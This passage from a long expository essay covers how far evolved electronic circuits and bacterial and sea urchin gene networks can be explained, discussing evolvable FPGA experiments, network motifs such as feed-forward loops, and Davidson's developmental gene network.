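Bird and Layzell knew of only one earlier device that had acquired a new sense in a similar way. In 1958 the cybernetician Gordon Pask passed current through a dish of ferrous sulphate solution, in which threads of iron grew between the electrodes and dissolved again. He rewarded useful behaviour with more current, and in about half a day the threads could distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one. Bird and Layzell argue that such devices must exist in the physical world and consist of parts that have no fixed role and respond to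 many kinds of influence. These conditions depend on the materials and the set-up, which an experimenter can change. Bird and Layzell accept that constraining evolution would make the circuits "more transparent", but would also rule out unconventional designs like the radio.

### More scores with loopholes

Bird and Layzell's device for measuring frequency was a precaution against aliasing, an error caused by sampling a signal too slowly. For example, a light that flashes 11 times a second appears to flash once a second in a film that takes ten frames a second. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) describes oscillators, evolved on FPGAs, that met their goal through this error. They ran at a multiple of the target frequency, which the measurement registered as the target. Their frequencies also varied with temperature and from chip to chip.

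Research of this kind almost stopped when Xilinx discontinued the FPGA family Thompson had used. Xilinx had published what each configuration bit did, but manufacturers of later chips kept this secret. Engineers eventually worked out the format for another chip, the Lattice iCE40. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) used this chip to evolve circuits without a clock again in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*.

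They set out to repeat an early experiment of Thompson's, in which the output had to pulse at a chosen frequency. The score depended only on the number of pulses in one second:

$$\text{fitness} = \frac{1}{|f - n|}$$

where $f$ is the desired number and $n$ the number counted. The best score reached the maximum after about 75 generations, but the best circuit of the final generation, the hundredth, pulsed irregularly. The output stayed high and dipped at uneven intervals, and the counter registered a pulse whenever the voltage came back up. On later measurements the count was off by as much as 100 Hz. Whitley and colleagues suggest, among other possible causes, that a one-second test may be too short to enforce regularity.

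Before this, they had measured how much supposedly identical chips differ. They built an oscillator by hand, a simple chain in which each cell triggers the next, and loaded it into four chips. It ran at 9.503, 9.912, 9.538 and 9.365 MHz, a difference of about 6% between the slowest and the fastest. The evolved circuit varied far more. On two other chips it produced no output, and on another it ran at roughly 30 kHz, far from the frequency it had evolved to produce. When they heated the original chip to 62 °C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude before the output fell to 0 volts. In a refrigerator at 7 °C, the circuit produced no output for several minutes, until the chip had warmed up.

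A circuit can depend on a particular chip and still be easy to understand. Manufacturing differences affect both oscillators, but in the handmade one the reason is easy to see: the signal takes slightly longer to pass along the chain on some chips. Whitley and colleagues have no such explanation for the evolved one, and they say it will take more work to establish how and why its sensitivities arise.

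*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) replicated Thompson's experiment on an iCE40 and evolved a circuit that tells tones apart. Its system can load over 130 times as many configurations per second as earlier ones. This makes it practical to evolve many solutions to the same task and compare them, which Thompson could hardly do when a single run took weeks.

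### Selecting for circuits that work on every chip

Each circuit described so far evolved on one piece of hardware in one room, so any peculiarity of that hardware or room could become part of the solution. Thompson had proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures. *Evolving Hardware*, a review by Gordon and Bentley, reports that he later evolved the tone detector's final population further on five chips, which he kept at the limits of the conditions he wanted the circuits to tolerate. Some robustness evolved in four of five cases.

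A later experiment went further. Thompson and Layzell (2000), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, set the same task on the same type of chip, and again gave the search 100 cells. Silva, Floriano and Goldman (2009), in *Aplicação de algoritmos evolutivos em circuitos eletrônicos*, a study of that experiment in Portuguese, describe the procedure in detail. The computer loaded each candidate into four chips, which differed in manufacturer, temperature and power supply, and used a different region of each chip. If $i^c_t$ is the average output of chip $c$ during test tone $t$, and there are $T$ tones in all, the score was

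$$F = \min_{c}\left[\frac{1}{2T}\left|\sum_{t\in S_1} i^c_t - \sum_{t\in S_{10}} i^c_t\right| - P^c\right]$$

where $S_1$ and $S_{10}$ are again the sets of 1 kHz and 10 kHz tones. The term $P^c$ is a penalty for stray jumps in the output, which began at zero weight. Because the formula takes the minimum over the four chips, a candidate was only as good as its worst performance.

Thompson and Layzell also provided a 6 MHz clock signal, which the original circuit had lacked. Each cell could use it or ignore it. The search did not have to produce a conventional clocked design, or even one that behaved digitally.

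The final circuit worked on all four chips and in every condition tested. It ran for 24 hours without a false jump, and it still worked at −50 °C. The original detector had worked perfectly only over a range of about ten degrees. The new circuit's one drawback was that it took a few cycles to respond when the tone changed, while the original took only half a cycle.

PSpice, a standard simulation program, reproduced the new circuit's behaviour using only two ordinary digital properties of each component, its logic and its delay, without any fine adjustment. The simulation ran more than 60,000 times slower than the real circuit. Similar attempts to simulate the original circuit had failed completely.

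Silva and colleagues also describe the mechanism. Three cells form an oscillator that responds differently to the two tones. With one tone, it switches an odd number of times in each cycle and ends in the opposite state. With the other, it returns to the state where it started. On their own, the three cells would give an alternating output for the first tone and a constant output for the second. The remaining cells correct this by delaying the signal that feeds back into the oscillator. Simulation also revealed a weak point in just one cell, where the input sometimes changed too quickly for the clocked memory element to register it reliably.

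This is the best evidence that the conditions of selection made the original detector opaque. Both circuits came from a blind search that scored only behaviour, but one depended on an unknown physical effect that was absent from the other. A likely reason is that stray capacitance varies from chip to chip, while the manufacturer guarantees the logic of every cell on every chip. When only the worst score counts, a candidate that relies on one chip's stray capacitance scores lower than one that relies on logic.

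However, Thompson and Layzell both used four chips and added a clock, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from each change. The clock may have helped by giving the circuit a regular signal to measure a pulse against. Without one, a circuit made of very fast cells needs some slow process to measure the pulse, and in the original circuit that process was the part nobody could explain. The earlier run on five chips might help separate the two effects, since it apparently had no clock, but Gordon and Bentley do not say whether anyone could model its circuits as digital logic.

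Although the new circuit was simulated successfully, Silva and colleagues conclude that nobody yet completely understands its behaviour. Gordon and Bentley note that it is full of transients, brief signals that a conventional designer would try to eliminate, and they doubt that anyone could have found the circuit by the usual methods of digital design. The digital description establishes the physical mechanism and allows accurate prediction, but it does not explain why this particular arrangement of delays works.

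Robustness also disappears quickly when circuits are no longer selected for it. The engineer Adrian Stoica and his colleagues took circuits that had failed at extreme temperatures and evolved them further at those temperatures. The circuits recovered, but Gordon and Bentley report that after 200 generations the circuits often did worse at ordinary temperatures, where they had previously worked perfectly.

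Stoica, Zebulum and colleagues, in *Taking evolutionary circuit design from experimentation to implementation*, criticise the field for concentrating on the desired response and neglecting what a practical circuit needs. One of Stoica's remedies was to score some candidates on hardware and others in simulation. A design can then survive for many generations only if the real device behaves as the engineer's model predicts, so the method selects fairly directly for predictability. In one project, the group combined this method with tests at different frequencies, voltages, temperatures and electrical loads. Some of the evolved circuits failed the complete set of final tests, but every circuit that had gone through the full range of validation worked when made in silicon.

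### Evolved designs with nothing hidden

Evolving a circuit entirely in simulation removes the problem of unknown physics, because the program contains every effect that the circuit can use. As Layzell notes, the analyst can also look at the signal at any point. But the circuit may not work in reality. The computer scientist John Koza and his colleagues evolved many circuits in a standard simulator, and Gordon and Bentley report that these were impractical to build because they relied on extremely high currents. Koza's circuits depended on the simulator allowing such currents, whereas Layzell's radios depended on a part of the physical world that he had not thought to exclude.

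Evolved circuits can lack modules and still have an explanation. Before he evolved the tone detector, Thompson had simulated 100 logic gates, each with a delay of about a nanosecond, and evolved them into a 4 kHz oscillator. One cycle lasted about 250,000 times as long as a gate's delay. Layzell reports that the circuit produced this slow rhythm from a beat between two fast oscillations. Gordon and Bentley describe what seems to be the same circuit, and report that a program that looks for groups of closely connected parts found no significant modules in it. The beat explains the rhythm, although the wiring alone would have suggested that the circuit could not be explained. This explanation concerns what the signals do over time, and it does not need a separate block of gates for each oscillation.

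An evolved circuit can also use a mechanism that no engineer has used before. Thompson and Christoph Wasshuber used a simulation to evolve a NOR gate made of quantum dots, tiny structures between which single electrons can jump. The search could change little except the size, shape and position of the dots. Gordon and Bentley explain that the gate relied on stochastic resonance, in which random thermal motion helps a signal to get through. They describe this as new to circuit design, but physicists already had a name and a theory for it, so the designers could recognise it.

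Julian Miller and his colleagues hoped to learn general design principles from evolved circuits. They worked in simulation with ordinary logic gates and allowed no feedback, so that signals could travel only from input to output. This ruled out the memory effects that made the tone detector so difficult. They evolved many circuits that add one-bit and two-bit numbers, then compared them and found the principle of the ripple adder, which is the way people add on paper. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the digits in column $i$ and $c_i$ is the carry from the column before, the sum digit and the next carry are

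$$s_i = a_i \oplus b_i \oplus c_i, \qquad c_{i+1} = (a_i \land b_i) \lor \bigl(c_i \land (a_i \oplus b_i)\bigr)$$

where $\oplus$ means "one or the other but not both", $\land$ means "and", and $\lor$ means "or". The same two rules work for every column, so someone who finds them in a two-bit adder can build an adder of any size. Engineers had known this principle for a long time, which made it easier to recognise. Miller's group stressed that nobody had built it into the search.

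Multipliers were harder to explain. The group evolved two-bit and three-bit multipliers that Gordon and Bentley call much more compact than conventional ones, and again looked for common principles, this time with the help of a data-mining program. Gordon and Bentley describe the method but mention no new principle found with it. An analyst can say exactly what every gate in such a multiplier computes and still be unable to explain the principle behind the whole design or how to extend it to larger numbers.

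Small circuits of this kind allow the strictest form of bound. A three-bit multiplier has only 64 possible inputs, so a computer can test them all and establish that the circuit is always correct. When Miller and his colleague Peter Thomson scored candidates on only part of the table of inputs and outputs, the search did not produce multipliers that were correct on the rest, even if they drew a new random selection for each generation. Complete testing soon becomes impossible as the numbers being multiplied get longer, since two 32-bit numbers have about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ combinations.

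Sekanina (2005), in a thesis on the evolutionary design of computing systems, is more pessimistic about the whole field. He accepts that evolution can produce a system that meets its specification, but writes that "in general, we do not understand how and why the system performs a computation." The compact multipliers can be traced gate by gate to see how they compute, but Miller's group was still looking for an explanation of why they work.

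## Which small circuits inside cells have been explained, and are the explanations sound?

Julian Miller's group compared many evolved adders to find a principle they shared. Biologists can make a similar comparison inside a single cell, because a few small wiring patterns recur in the gene network of *E. coli*, which has hundreds of parts. A pattern is called a network motif if it occurs far more often in the real network than in randomised versions of it. Uri Alon's laboratory introduced the idea, and motifs feature prominently in his textbook *An Introduction to Systems Biology*, which helped change Wentworth's mind about evolved systems.

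### Counting arrows

In Alon's diagram of the *E. coli* network, each node is an operon, a run of neighbouring genes that the cell copies into RNA together. Arrows lead from each operon that encodes a transcription factor to the operons that the factor controls. The diagram has 424 nodes and 519 arrows. Some transcription factors control their own genes, so some arrows lead back to the node where they start.

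To judge whether this happens more often than chance would allow, imagine throwing the 519 arrows down at random. Each one has a 1 in 424 chance of ending where it started, so with $E$ arrows and $N$ nodes the expected number of self-regulating genes is

$$\frac{E}{N} = \frac{519}{424} \approx 1.2$$

The real network has about 40 arrows that return to the node they left. The University of Helsinki's *Lecture 5* (2009), a set of course notes on the textbook, gives the standard deviation for random networks as about 1.1, which places the real count 35 standard deviations above the random average. Only nodes that encode transcription factors can send out arrows, but this doesn't change the calculation, since each arrow still has a 1 in 424 chance of returning to its own node.

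The textbook's 519 arrows may leave out self-regulation altogether. The data behind the network list 577 interactions, and removing the 58 that are self-regulating leaves exactly 519. The conclusion still holds, because 577 random arrows would give only 1.4 self-regulating genes, compared with the 58 in the data.

Most of the self-regulating factors are repressors that shut down their own genes, which speeds up their response. Suppose the cell loses a protein at rate $a$, through breakdown or dilution by growth. An ordinary gene takes $\ln 2/a$ to bring its protein halfway to the final level. A self-repressing gene can start at a much higher production rate $\beta$ and stop almost abruptly at the level $K$ where repression sets in, so it gets halfway in about $K/2\beta$. With $a = 1$, $\beta = 5$ and $K = 1$, the self-repressing gene takes 0.1 units of time and the ordinary gene 0.69. An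 experiment with a fluorescent repressor in growing *E. coli* found a similar gain, with a rise time of about a fifth of a cell generation instead of a whole one.

### A loop that ignores short signals

Three genes can regulate one another in 13 different patterns. *Analysis of feedforward loops*, a chapter from a Caltech course, explains how biologists decide which of these patterns are motifs. They compare the real network with randomized versions in which every gene keeps its number of incoming and outgoing arrows but its partners change. To make these versions, they imagine cutting every arrow in half and joining each front half to a randomly chosen back half. Arrows placed entirely at random would make a poor comparison, because a few transcription factors control a great many genes and most control only a few.

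Networks randomised in this way contain an average of 7 feed-forward loops, give or take 5, while the *E. coli* network contains 42. None of the other 12 patterns is clearly more common than in the randomised networks. Yeast and the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* show almost the same profile.

In a feed-forward loop, gene X regulates gene Y, and X and Y both regulate gene Z. Each of these three interactions can be activating or repressing, so there are eight kinds of loop. A loop is coherent if X's direct effect on Z has the same sign as its effect through Y, and incoherent if the signs are opposite. In the most common kind, all three interactions are activating.

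Suppose that Z switches on only when X and Y are both active, and that a signal activates X at time 0. The cell starts making Y at a constant rate and loses it at rate $a$, so Y rises towards a steady level $Y_{st}$:

$$Y(t) = Y_{st}\,(1 - e^{-at})$$

Z has to wait until Y reaches the level $K$ that can switch it on. If this happens at time $T$, then $K = Y_{st}(1 - e^{-aT})$, so $e^{-aT} = 1 - K/Y_{st}$ and

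$$T = \frac{1}{a}\,\ln\!\left[\frac{1}{1 - K/Y_{st}}\right]$$

If $K/Y_{st} = 0.5$, the delay is $\ln 2/a$. If the cell doesn't break down Y, only growth dilutes it, by half in each generation. The delay is then one generation, which is 30 minutes in a culture that doubles every half hour. If X switches off before the delay is over, Z never turns on. If X switches off later, Z turns off at once because it needs both X and Y. The loop therefore filters out brief signals and passes on long ones, with a delay at the start of the signal but not at the end. Biologists call this a sign-sensitive delay.

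This behaviour depends on how Z combines its inputs from X and Y, as well as on the wiring. If either X or Y is enough to switch Z on, the delay comes when the signal ends instead of when it starts, because Z stays on until Y has decayed from $Y_{st}$ to $K$.

| Z needs | Delay when the signal starts | Delay when the signal stops |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | $\frac{1}{a}\ln\left[\frac{1}{1-K/Y_{st}}\right]$ | none |
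| X or Y | none | $\frac{1}{a}\ln\left[\frac{Y_{st}}{K}\right]$ |

In *E. coli*, a loop much like the second kind prolongs the production of flagella, the rotating filaments the bacterium swims with.

### Does the loop do this in living cells?

In *The coherent feedforward loop serves as a sign-sensitive delay element*, Mangan, Zaslaver and Alon (2003) tested the prediction on the genes that let *E. coli* feed on the sugar arabinose. X is the transcription factor CRP. When the cell is short of glucose, its preferred sugar, the signal molecule cAMP builds up and activates CRP. Y is AraC, which senses arabinose. Both must be active before the cell makes the enzymes that digest arabinose, so a short dip in glucose should not be enough to start production.

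The researchers switched the supply of cAMP on and off in sharp steps and tracked the genes' activity with a green fluorescent protein. As the model predicts, the system responded late when the signal came on and promptly when it went off. This shows that a system with the right wiring behaves as predicted. It is weaker evidence that the loop causes the behaviour, since something else in the arabinose system could also delay the start.

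A later experiment from the same laboratory gives better evidence about cause, but for another kind of loop. In the most common incoherent loop, X activates both Y and Z, while Y represses Z. Production of Z can therefore start fast, then slow once enough Y has built up. *The incoherent feed forward loop accelerates the response time* (2006) reports this fast start in the system for digesting galactose, another sugar. The acceleration disappeared in strains and conditions that disrupted the loop. These disruptions amount to an ablation test, and the result supports the loop as the cause of the acceleration, even though several other feedback loops surround it in the cell.

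Measurements on many cells at once can hide differences between them. *Single Cell Kinetics of Phenotypic Switching in the Arabinose Utilization System* reports that each bacterium switches its arabinose genes on abruptly after arabinose is added, but some wait much longer than others. When there is less arabinose, the waits are longer on average and vary more. These results don't contradict those of Mangan and colleagues, who changed cAMP and not arabinose, but they do mean that the formula for $T$ can describe a typical response without predicting when a particular cell will switch.

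### How a bacterium gets used to its surroundings

*E. coli* swims in straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that point it in a new direction. When an attractant such as a nutrient becomes more concentrated, the bacterium tumbles less often. After a while, tumbling returns to its earlier rate, even though the attractant is still there. Biologists call this exact adaptation, and it leaves the bacterium ready to sense the next change.

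Active receptors on the cell's surface set off a chain of reactions that makes the cell tumble. Attractant makes the receptors less active. Two enzymes adjust the receptors' activity more slowly. CheR attaches methyl groups, small chemical tags that make the receptors more active, and CheB removes these tags.

One could imagine a cell in which the added methyl groups happen to make up exactly for the activity lost to the attractant. That would require a precise match between several reaction rates, and almost any change in the amount of an enzyme would spoil it. Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler proposed a different explanation in 1997. In their model, CheR works at a constant rate whatever the receptors are doing, and CheB removes methyl groups only from active receptors. If $M$ is the total number of methyl groups and $A$ the number of active receptors, a simple version of the model is

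$$\frac{dM}{dt} = v_R R - v_B B\,\frac{A}{K_B + A}$$

where $R$ and $B$ are the amounts of CheR and CheB, $v_R$ and $v_B$ are their maximum working rates, and $K_B$ is the number of active receptors at which CheB works at half speed. The methyl groups stop changing when the two terms are equal, which happens at

$$A^{*} = \frac{K_B\, v_R R}{v_B B - v_R R}$$

The amount of attractant does not appear in this expression. Attractant lowers $A$ at first, so CheB slows down while CheR continues, and methyl groups accumulate until $A$ returns to $A^{*}$. Engineers use the same principle, called integral feedback, in controllers that add up the error over time until it is gone.

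The expression also shows which properties should depend on the enzyme amounts. With made-up values of $K_B = 10$, $v_B B = 3$ and $v_R R = 1$, the number of active receptors settles at 5. Doubling the amount of CheR raises this number to 20, so the cell tumbles at a very different rate, but the number still returns to 20 after any lasting change in attractant.

In 1999 Alon, Surette and colleagues tested this by systematically changing the amounts of the chemotaxis proteins in living cells. The cells' steady behaviour and adaptation time varied strongly, but the precision of adaptation did not change. In a model that relied on finely matched rates, the precision would have changed too. In a later experiment, researchers made cells overproduce all the chemotaxis proteins together, by up to 6.6 times, and the cells could still navigate.

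Few explanations of evolved systems are as complete as this one. It identifies the parts and their roles, and also the conditions under which its result is guaranteed, because the algebra covers every combination of protein levels for which its assumptions hold. CheB must be able to remove methyl groups faster than CheR adds them, or there is no steady level. The receptors must also have free methylation sites, and each receptor has only a limited number of sites.

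Few designs seem able to produce adaptation. *Cumulative dose responses for adapting biological systems* notes that it generally requires either negative feedback, as in chemotaxis, or an incoherent feed-forward loop. This illustrates de Lorenzo's suggestion that hard tasks have few solutions.

### Is the comparison with random networks fair?

The physicist Nigel Goldenfeld (2007) praised *An Introduction to Systems Biology* for comparing its models with plenty of experimental data, but wanted evolution to play a more central part. Much of the criticism of motifs also concerns evolution. The experiments on arabinose and galactose show what certain loops do. Alon also claims that cells have so many of these loops because natural selection favoured what they do, but the evidence for this is mostly statistical.

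Yael Artzy-Randrup and her colleagues criticised the statistics used to identify motifs in 2004. They connected nodes on a grid at random, making nearby nodes more likely to connect than distant ones. The network had no function, yet it contained more feed-forward loops than shuffled versions of it did. Shuffling removes the tendency of neighbours to connect, so any pattern that depends on this tendency looks like a motif. They were thinking of the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, in which nearby nerve cells connect more often.

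Alon's group replied that distance alone produces the wrong mixture of patterns. If three neighbours are all connected and the arrows point in random directions, six of the eight possible arrangements are feed-forward loops and two are one-way cycles, in which each node acts on the next. A network shaped only by distance should therefore have one cycle for every three feed-forward loops, and both should be in excess. The worm doesn't fit this well, because the one-way cycle is not among the six motifs that Singh, Bhattacharya and Raman (2026) describe for it in *Network hypermotifs in biological systems*. Those are the feed-forward loop and five circuits with mutual feedback, in which two cells act on each other.

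This answers the toy model better than it answers the general objection. An excess of some pattern shows only that the real network did not arise by shuffling. Selection could have caused the excess, but so could any other process that shuffling fails to imitate. For gene networks, the obvious alternative is the way genomes grow.

### Loops as by-products of copied genes

Genomes grow largely by accident, when a cell copies a stretch of DNA twice. Suppose that a transcription factor X regulates itself and another gene Z, and that such an accident creates a second copy of X, called Y. At first the two genes encode the same protein and have the same control region, so each regulates itself, the other and Z. If a mutation then stops Y from regulating X, the three genes form a feed-forward loop without any selection for filtering signals.

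Ricard Solé and Sergi Valverde argued in 2006 that motifs are spandrels, the evolutionary biologists' term for features that arise as side effects of something else. Simple models in which a network grows by copying nodes and rewiring their connections produce motifs without selection for any function. In the same year, Otto Cordero and Paulien Hogeweg simulated random duplications, deletions and mutations of genes and of the sites where transcription factors bind, and compared the results with yeast. Feed-forward loops became over-represented in these simulations too.

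The loops found in *E. coli* don't fit the simplest version of this account. If X and Y are copies, they should act on Z in the same direction. About 70% of the self-regulating factors in *E. coli* repress themselves, so in most of the resulting loops X should also repress Y. But in the data from *Analysis of feedforward loops*, only about 5% of loops meet both conditions. About 37% are of the incoherent kind found in the galactose system, where X activates Z and Y represses it. Two unaltered copies cannot produce this kind of loop. Later mutations can change a factor's effect or connect it to new genes, so this evidence counts against the simplest version but not against duplication in general.

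Gavin Conant and Andreas Wagner reported in 2003 that the circuits in *E. coli* and yeast mostly arose separately, rather than through copying of a few ancestral circuits. Alon takes this kind of convergence as a sign that selection favoured the same patterns repeatedly. However, their finding rules out only the copying of entire loops. Duplication of single genes could also produce loops independently in many places.

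The evolutionary biologist Michael Lynch made the broadest case against the adaptive explanation in 2007, arguing that mutation, recombination and genetic drift (the random rise and fall of gene variants in a population) can produce many features of gene networks without selection for those features. The Helsinki course notes contain the opposite argument, that a change to a single letter of DNA can destroy an arrow, so a pattern that gave the organism no advantage would soon disappear. But the same notes say that a single-letter change can also create an arrow. How common a useless pattern should be depends on the balance between creation and loss, which can't be inferred from the fragility of arrows alone.

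Camas and Poyatos (2008), in *What Determines the Assembly of Transcriptional Network Motifs in Escherichia coli?*, looked for properties of transcription factors that would predict their motifs. They found that how specifically a factor senses a signal influences whether it regulates itself, while its tendency to form feed-forward loops depends on how many operons it controls. They think this only partly reconciles the two sides. Recent work has not settled the matter. *Counting Subnetworks Under Gene Duplication in Genetic Regulatory Networks* sets out to calculate how gene duplication affects such patterns, and notes that biologists have studied duplicated regulation much less than duplicated DNA sequences. *Structural determinants of soft memory in recurrent biological networks* takes it as established that natural selection shaped the wiring of *E. coli*.

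### Evolving the loop in a computer

Simulation can show whether selection for filtering would produce feed-forward loops. In 2019, Kun Xiong and his colleagues tested this with a model that included many complications of real cells, such as weak binding sites that mutations constantly create, delays in making proteins, and random noise. In some simulated populations, selection favored responding to a lasting signal and ignoring a short false one. The control populations evolved without this selection.

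Working feed-forward loops evolved readily under selection for filtering, but not in the controls. This supports the adaptive explanation over the claim that mutation alone would have produced the loops. But another pattern, the "diamond", also evolved to do the same job. In a diamond, X acts on two intermediate genes, one fast to respond and one slow, and both act on the output. When the only disturbance was noise from within the cell, the diamond evolved and the feed-forward loop did not.

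*Nonlinear delay differential equations and their application to modeling biological network motifs* traces the main behaviours of the feed-forward loop to the difference in delay between its two routes and the logic by which the target gene combines them. This helps explain the diamond, which gets its slow route from a slow gene rather than an extra step. An analyst who searched only for feed-forward loops would therefore miss some circuits that filter signals. Xiong's simulations show that selection can produce the loop under certain conditions, but they can't establish that those conditions held when the loops in *E. coli* arose.

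The loop in the arabinose system delays the response however it arose, so its origin doesn't affect the explanation of that system. But the origin of feed-forward loops does affect how far one can generalise. If selection favoured them because they filter signals, most of the 42 in *E. coli* probably do something similar. If they are by-products, each one needs its own experiment.

### Can anyone read function from wiring?

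A more direct objection is that the same wiring pattern can behave in many ways. Piers Ingram, Michael Stumpf and Jaroslav Stark showed this in 2006 for the bi-fan, a common motif in which two genes both regulate the same two others. Their model of it behaved in many ways, depending on the strengths of the interactions and other details. In 2015, Joshua Payne and Andreas Wagner computed the behaviour of nearly 17 million three-gene circuits. A single wiring pattern could produce anywhere from 12 to almost 30,000 patterns of gene activity, and most patterns of activity could come from more than one wiring pattern.

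Feed-forward loops with the same diagram of arrows can behave differently, depending on the ratio $K/Y_{st}$ in the formula for the delay. If the ratio is 0.1, the delay for a stable protein is about 0.15 generations, which would filter out almost nothing. At 0.9 the delay is 3.3 generations, and if $K$ is greater than $Y_{st}$, Z never switches on.

The good explanations have always drawn on more than wiring. In the arabinose system, biologists already knew that the target genes need both factors, and Mangan and colleagues measured the response. The objection does show that someone who finds a feed-forward loop on a map can't assume it is a filter. A motif suggests which behaviours to test for, but the tests have to be done in the cell.

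A correct account of a loop on its own may fail once the loop is connected to other circuits. In 2007 Alon thought that the motifs studied by then were connected in a way that lets biologists understand each one separately, and the galactose result supports this. Simulations by Singh and colleagues suggest otherwise. When one gene in a feed-forward loop also regulates itself, the loop generally gains two stable states, and its final output depends on the initial level of the input. In an incoherent loop with a self-regulating Y, a high initial input gives the familiar short pulse of Z, but a low one leads to a late, lasting rise. Y often regulates itself in *E. coli*, so this combination is common.

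Singh and colleagues also describe a disagreement about a circuit in human cells. The circuit controls the epithelial–mesenchymal transition, in which cells lose their attachments to their neighbours and become mobile, as some cancer cells do. Its core is two pairs of mutually repressing molecules. One research group models both pairs as switches. Another thinks the first pair only filters noise, while the second is a switch with three positions. The groups agree on the core wiring but disagree about what the first pair does, because they make different assumptions about the details.

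Some of those details concern molecules that a wiring diagram leaves out. Yang, Rousseau and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Inducible Genetic Circuits*, point out that modellers usually explore a circuit by varying how tightly a transcription factor binds to DNA, as if turning a dial. Living cells often adjust the circuit through small signal molecules, which change the fraction of factors that are active. If $K_d$ describes the binding of an active factor and $p_{act}(c)$ is the active fraction at signal concentration $c$, the dial that the cell can turn is

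$$K_d^{\text{eff}} = \frac{K_d}{p_{act}(c)}$$

With the values that Yang and colleagues used, $p_{act}$ could vary only about a thousandfold. A circuit may have two stable states in theory, but only under conditions that no concentration of the signal can produce. When the researchers also replaced the usual simplified binding formulas with more detailed ones, the circuits sometimes behaved quite differently. These results mostly cast doubt on theoretical predictions, since measurements in living cells already include the signal molecules' effects.

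### How much of the network do the motifs cover?

Another motif in *E. coli* consists of one transcription factor that alone controls a group of operons. The factor ArgR, for example, controls five operons with genes for making the amino acid arginine. If the operons respond at different levels of the factor, they switch on one after another and switch off in the reverse order. This order suits products that the cell has to build in stages, and may explain the timing of the flagella genes.

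More than 70% of operons, however, are part of, or connected to, six dense regions in which many transcription factors control many operons in overlapping combinations. The operons in each region have related biological functions, so the regions divide the network into meaningful parts. One region, for example, contains operons that become active when the cell runs out of food and stops growing. But almost every operon has its own combination of factors. Finding the motif narrows down where to look, but explaining what a region computes still requires working out how each operon combines its inputs, and most of that work remains.

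The map also shows only which transcription factors bind to which stretches of DNA, and the effects of this binding take minutes. Apart from self-regulation, the feedback loops in *E. coli* run through interactions between proteins, which often take less than a second. The feedback behind exact adaptation is of this kind, so none of it appears among the map's 519 arrows.

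## Can the gene network that builds an embryo be explained?

Proteins carry out exact adaptation in *E. coli*, but genes control much of the development of an early animal embryo. The embryo's cells carry the same DNA but become gut, skeleton or muscle because different genes are active in different places and at different times. An explanation has to cover dozens of genes at once, in groups of cells that signal to one another.

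The biologist Eric Davidson spent decades at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) studying a network of this kind in a sea urchin. The network controls the endomesoderm, the cells that form the animal's gut, skeleton, muscles and immune system, according to a 2012 Caltech press release. Deichmann (2023), in *Self-Organization and Genomic Causality in Models of Morphogenesis*, considers Davidson's model the most successful causal explanation of a complex organism's early development.

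### Blocking genes one at a time

*A Genomic Regulatory Network for Development* (Davidson, 2002) describes an early version of the map, which covered the first 24 hours of development and more than 40 of the roughly 8,500 genes active in the embryo. The sea urchin suited the project because its larva has only 10 to 12 cell types, and few regulatory steps separate the first differences between cells from the finished cell types.

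To find out what a gene does, the researchers usually injected eggs with a morpholino, a short synthetic molecule that sticks to the gene's RNA and stops the cell from making the protein. They then measured the RNA of many other genes, and counted an effect only if the level fell below 30% or rose above 300% of normal. If blocking gene A lowers the RNA level of gene B, A normally activates B, and if the level rises, A normally represses B.

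A test like this can't show whether A controls C directly, because if A activates B and B activates C, blocking A lowers the activity of both B and C. In some cases the researchers blocked A and supplied B's RNA artificially, to see whether C recovered. They also left out any link between genes active in different cells or at different times. The best test is to check the DNA, because if A controls C directly, the DNA that controls C must contain a site where A's protein binds. To find these control regions, the group compared the urchin's DNA with that of a related species and looked for short patches that had stayed similar for about 50 million years. Each arrow on the map is therefore a testable prediction about a DNA sequence, though by 2002 the group had confirmed only some of them.

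For example, when the protein made by the gene *foxa* was blocked, several other genes became much more active, so *foxa* must normally repress them. One of them, *bra*, is active around the opening where the gut folds inwards. The researchers attached the control DNA of *bra* to a reporter, a gene whose activity is easy to detect, and found that blocking *foxa* let the reporter come on in the front part of the gut as well. So *foxa* normally keeps *bra* switched off there. In the map, *foxa* also represses itself while other genes keep activating it, which should make its activity rise and fall. Measurements showed that its activity rises, falls and rises again.

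The map explains why blocking another gene, *gcm*, produces albino larvae. Neighbouring cells make a signal protein called Delta, which activates a receptor called Notch. Activated Notch switches on *gcm*, which switches on a gene that the larva probably needs to make its red pigment.

### One gene's rule, hour by hour

The same gene shows how such findings become rules that a computer can run. Istrail and Peter, in *How Does the Regulatory Genome Work?*, describe two separate control regions next to *gcm*. One responds to the Delta/Notch signal. The other works only if two proteins are both present, the product of *gcm* itself and that of a gene called *six1/2*. Either region is enough to switch the gene on. Two further links complete a circle, since *gcm* activates *gatae* and *gatae* activates *six1/2*. If $D$ stands for the signal and each gene takes one hour to affect the next, the rules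 are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{gcm}(t) &= D(t)\ \lor\ \bigl[\text{gcm}(t-1)\land\text{six}(t-1)\bigr]\\
\text{gatae}(t) &= \text{gcm}(t-1)\\
\text{six}(t) &= \text{gatae}(t-1)
\end{aligned}$$

The result depends on how long the signal lasts:

| Hour | Genes on, if the signal lasts 4 hours | Genes on, if it lasts 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | *gcm* | *gcm* |
| 1 | *gcm*, *gatae* | *gatae* |
| 2 | all three | *six1/2* |
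| 3 | all three | none |
| 4 (both signals over) | all three | none |

After the longer signal, the three genes keep one another on indefinitely. Under these rules the signal has to last at least three hours, the time activation takes to go once round the circle. The circuit filters out short signals, as the feed-forward loop in the arabinose system does, but it also stays on after a long signal ends. That is useful in an embryo, where the Delta signal lasts only a few hours and the cells have to stay pigment cells afterwards.

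A rule like this can depend on a good deal of machinery. The best-studied control system in the sea urchin is a stretch of 2,300 DNA letters that controls *endo16*, a gene active in the midgut. It has more than 30 binding sites for 13 different proteins. Davidson's group cut it into seven pieces and tested them separately and in combination. Three pieces activate the gene and four keep it off in the wrong tissues. The piece nearest the gene, called A, activates it early in development and later multiplies the effect of piece B by four. The four repressing pieces have no effect without A, even though A is itself an activator, and nobody could have learned this by testing each piece alone.

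### Running the whole network

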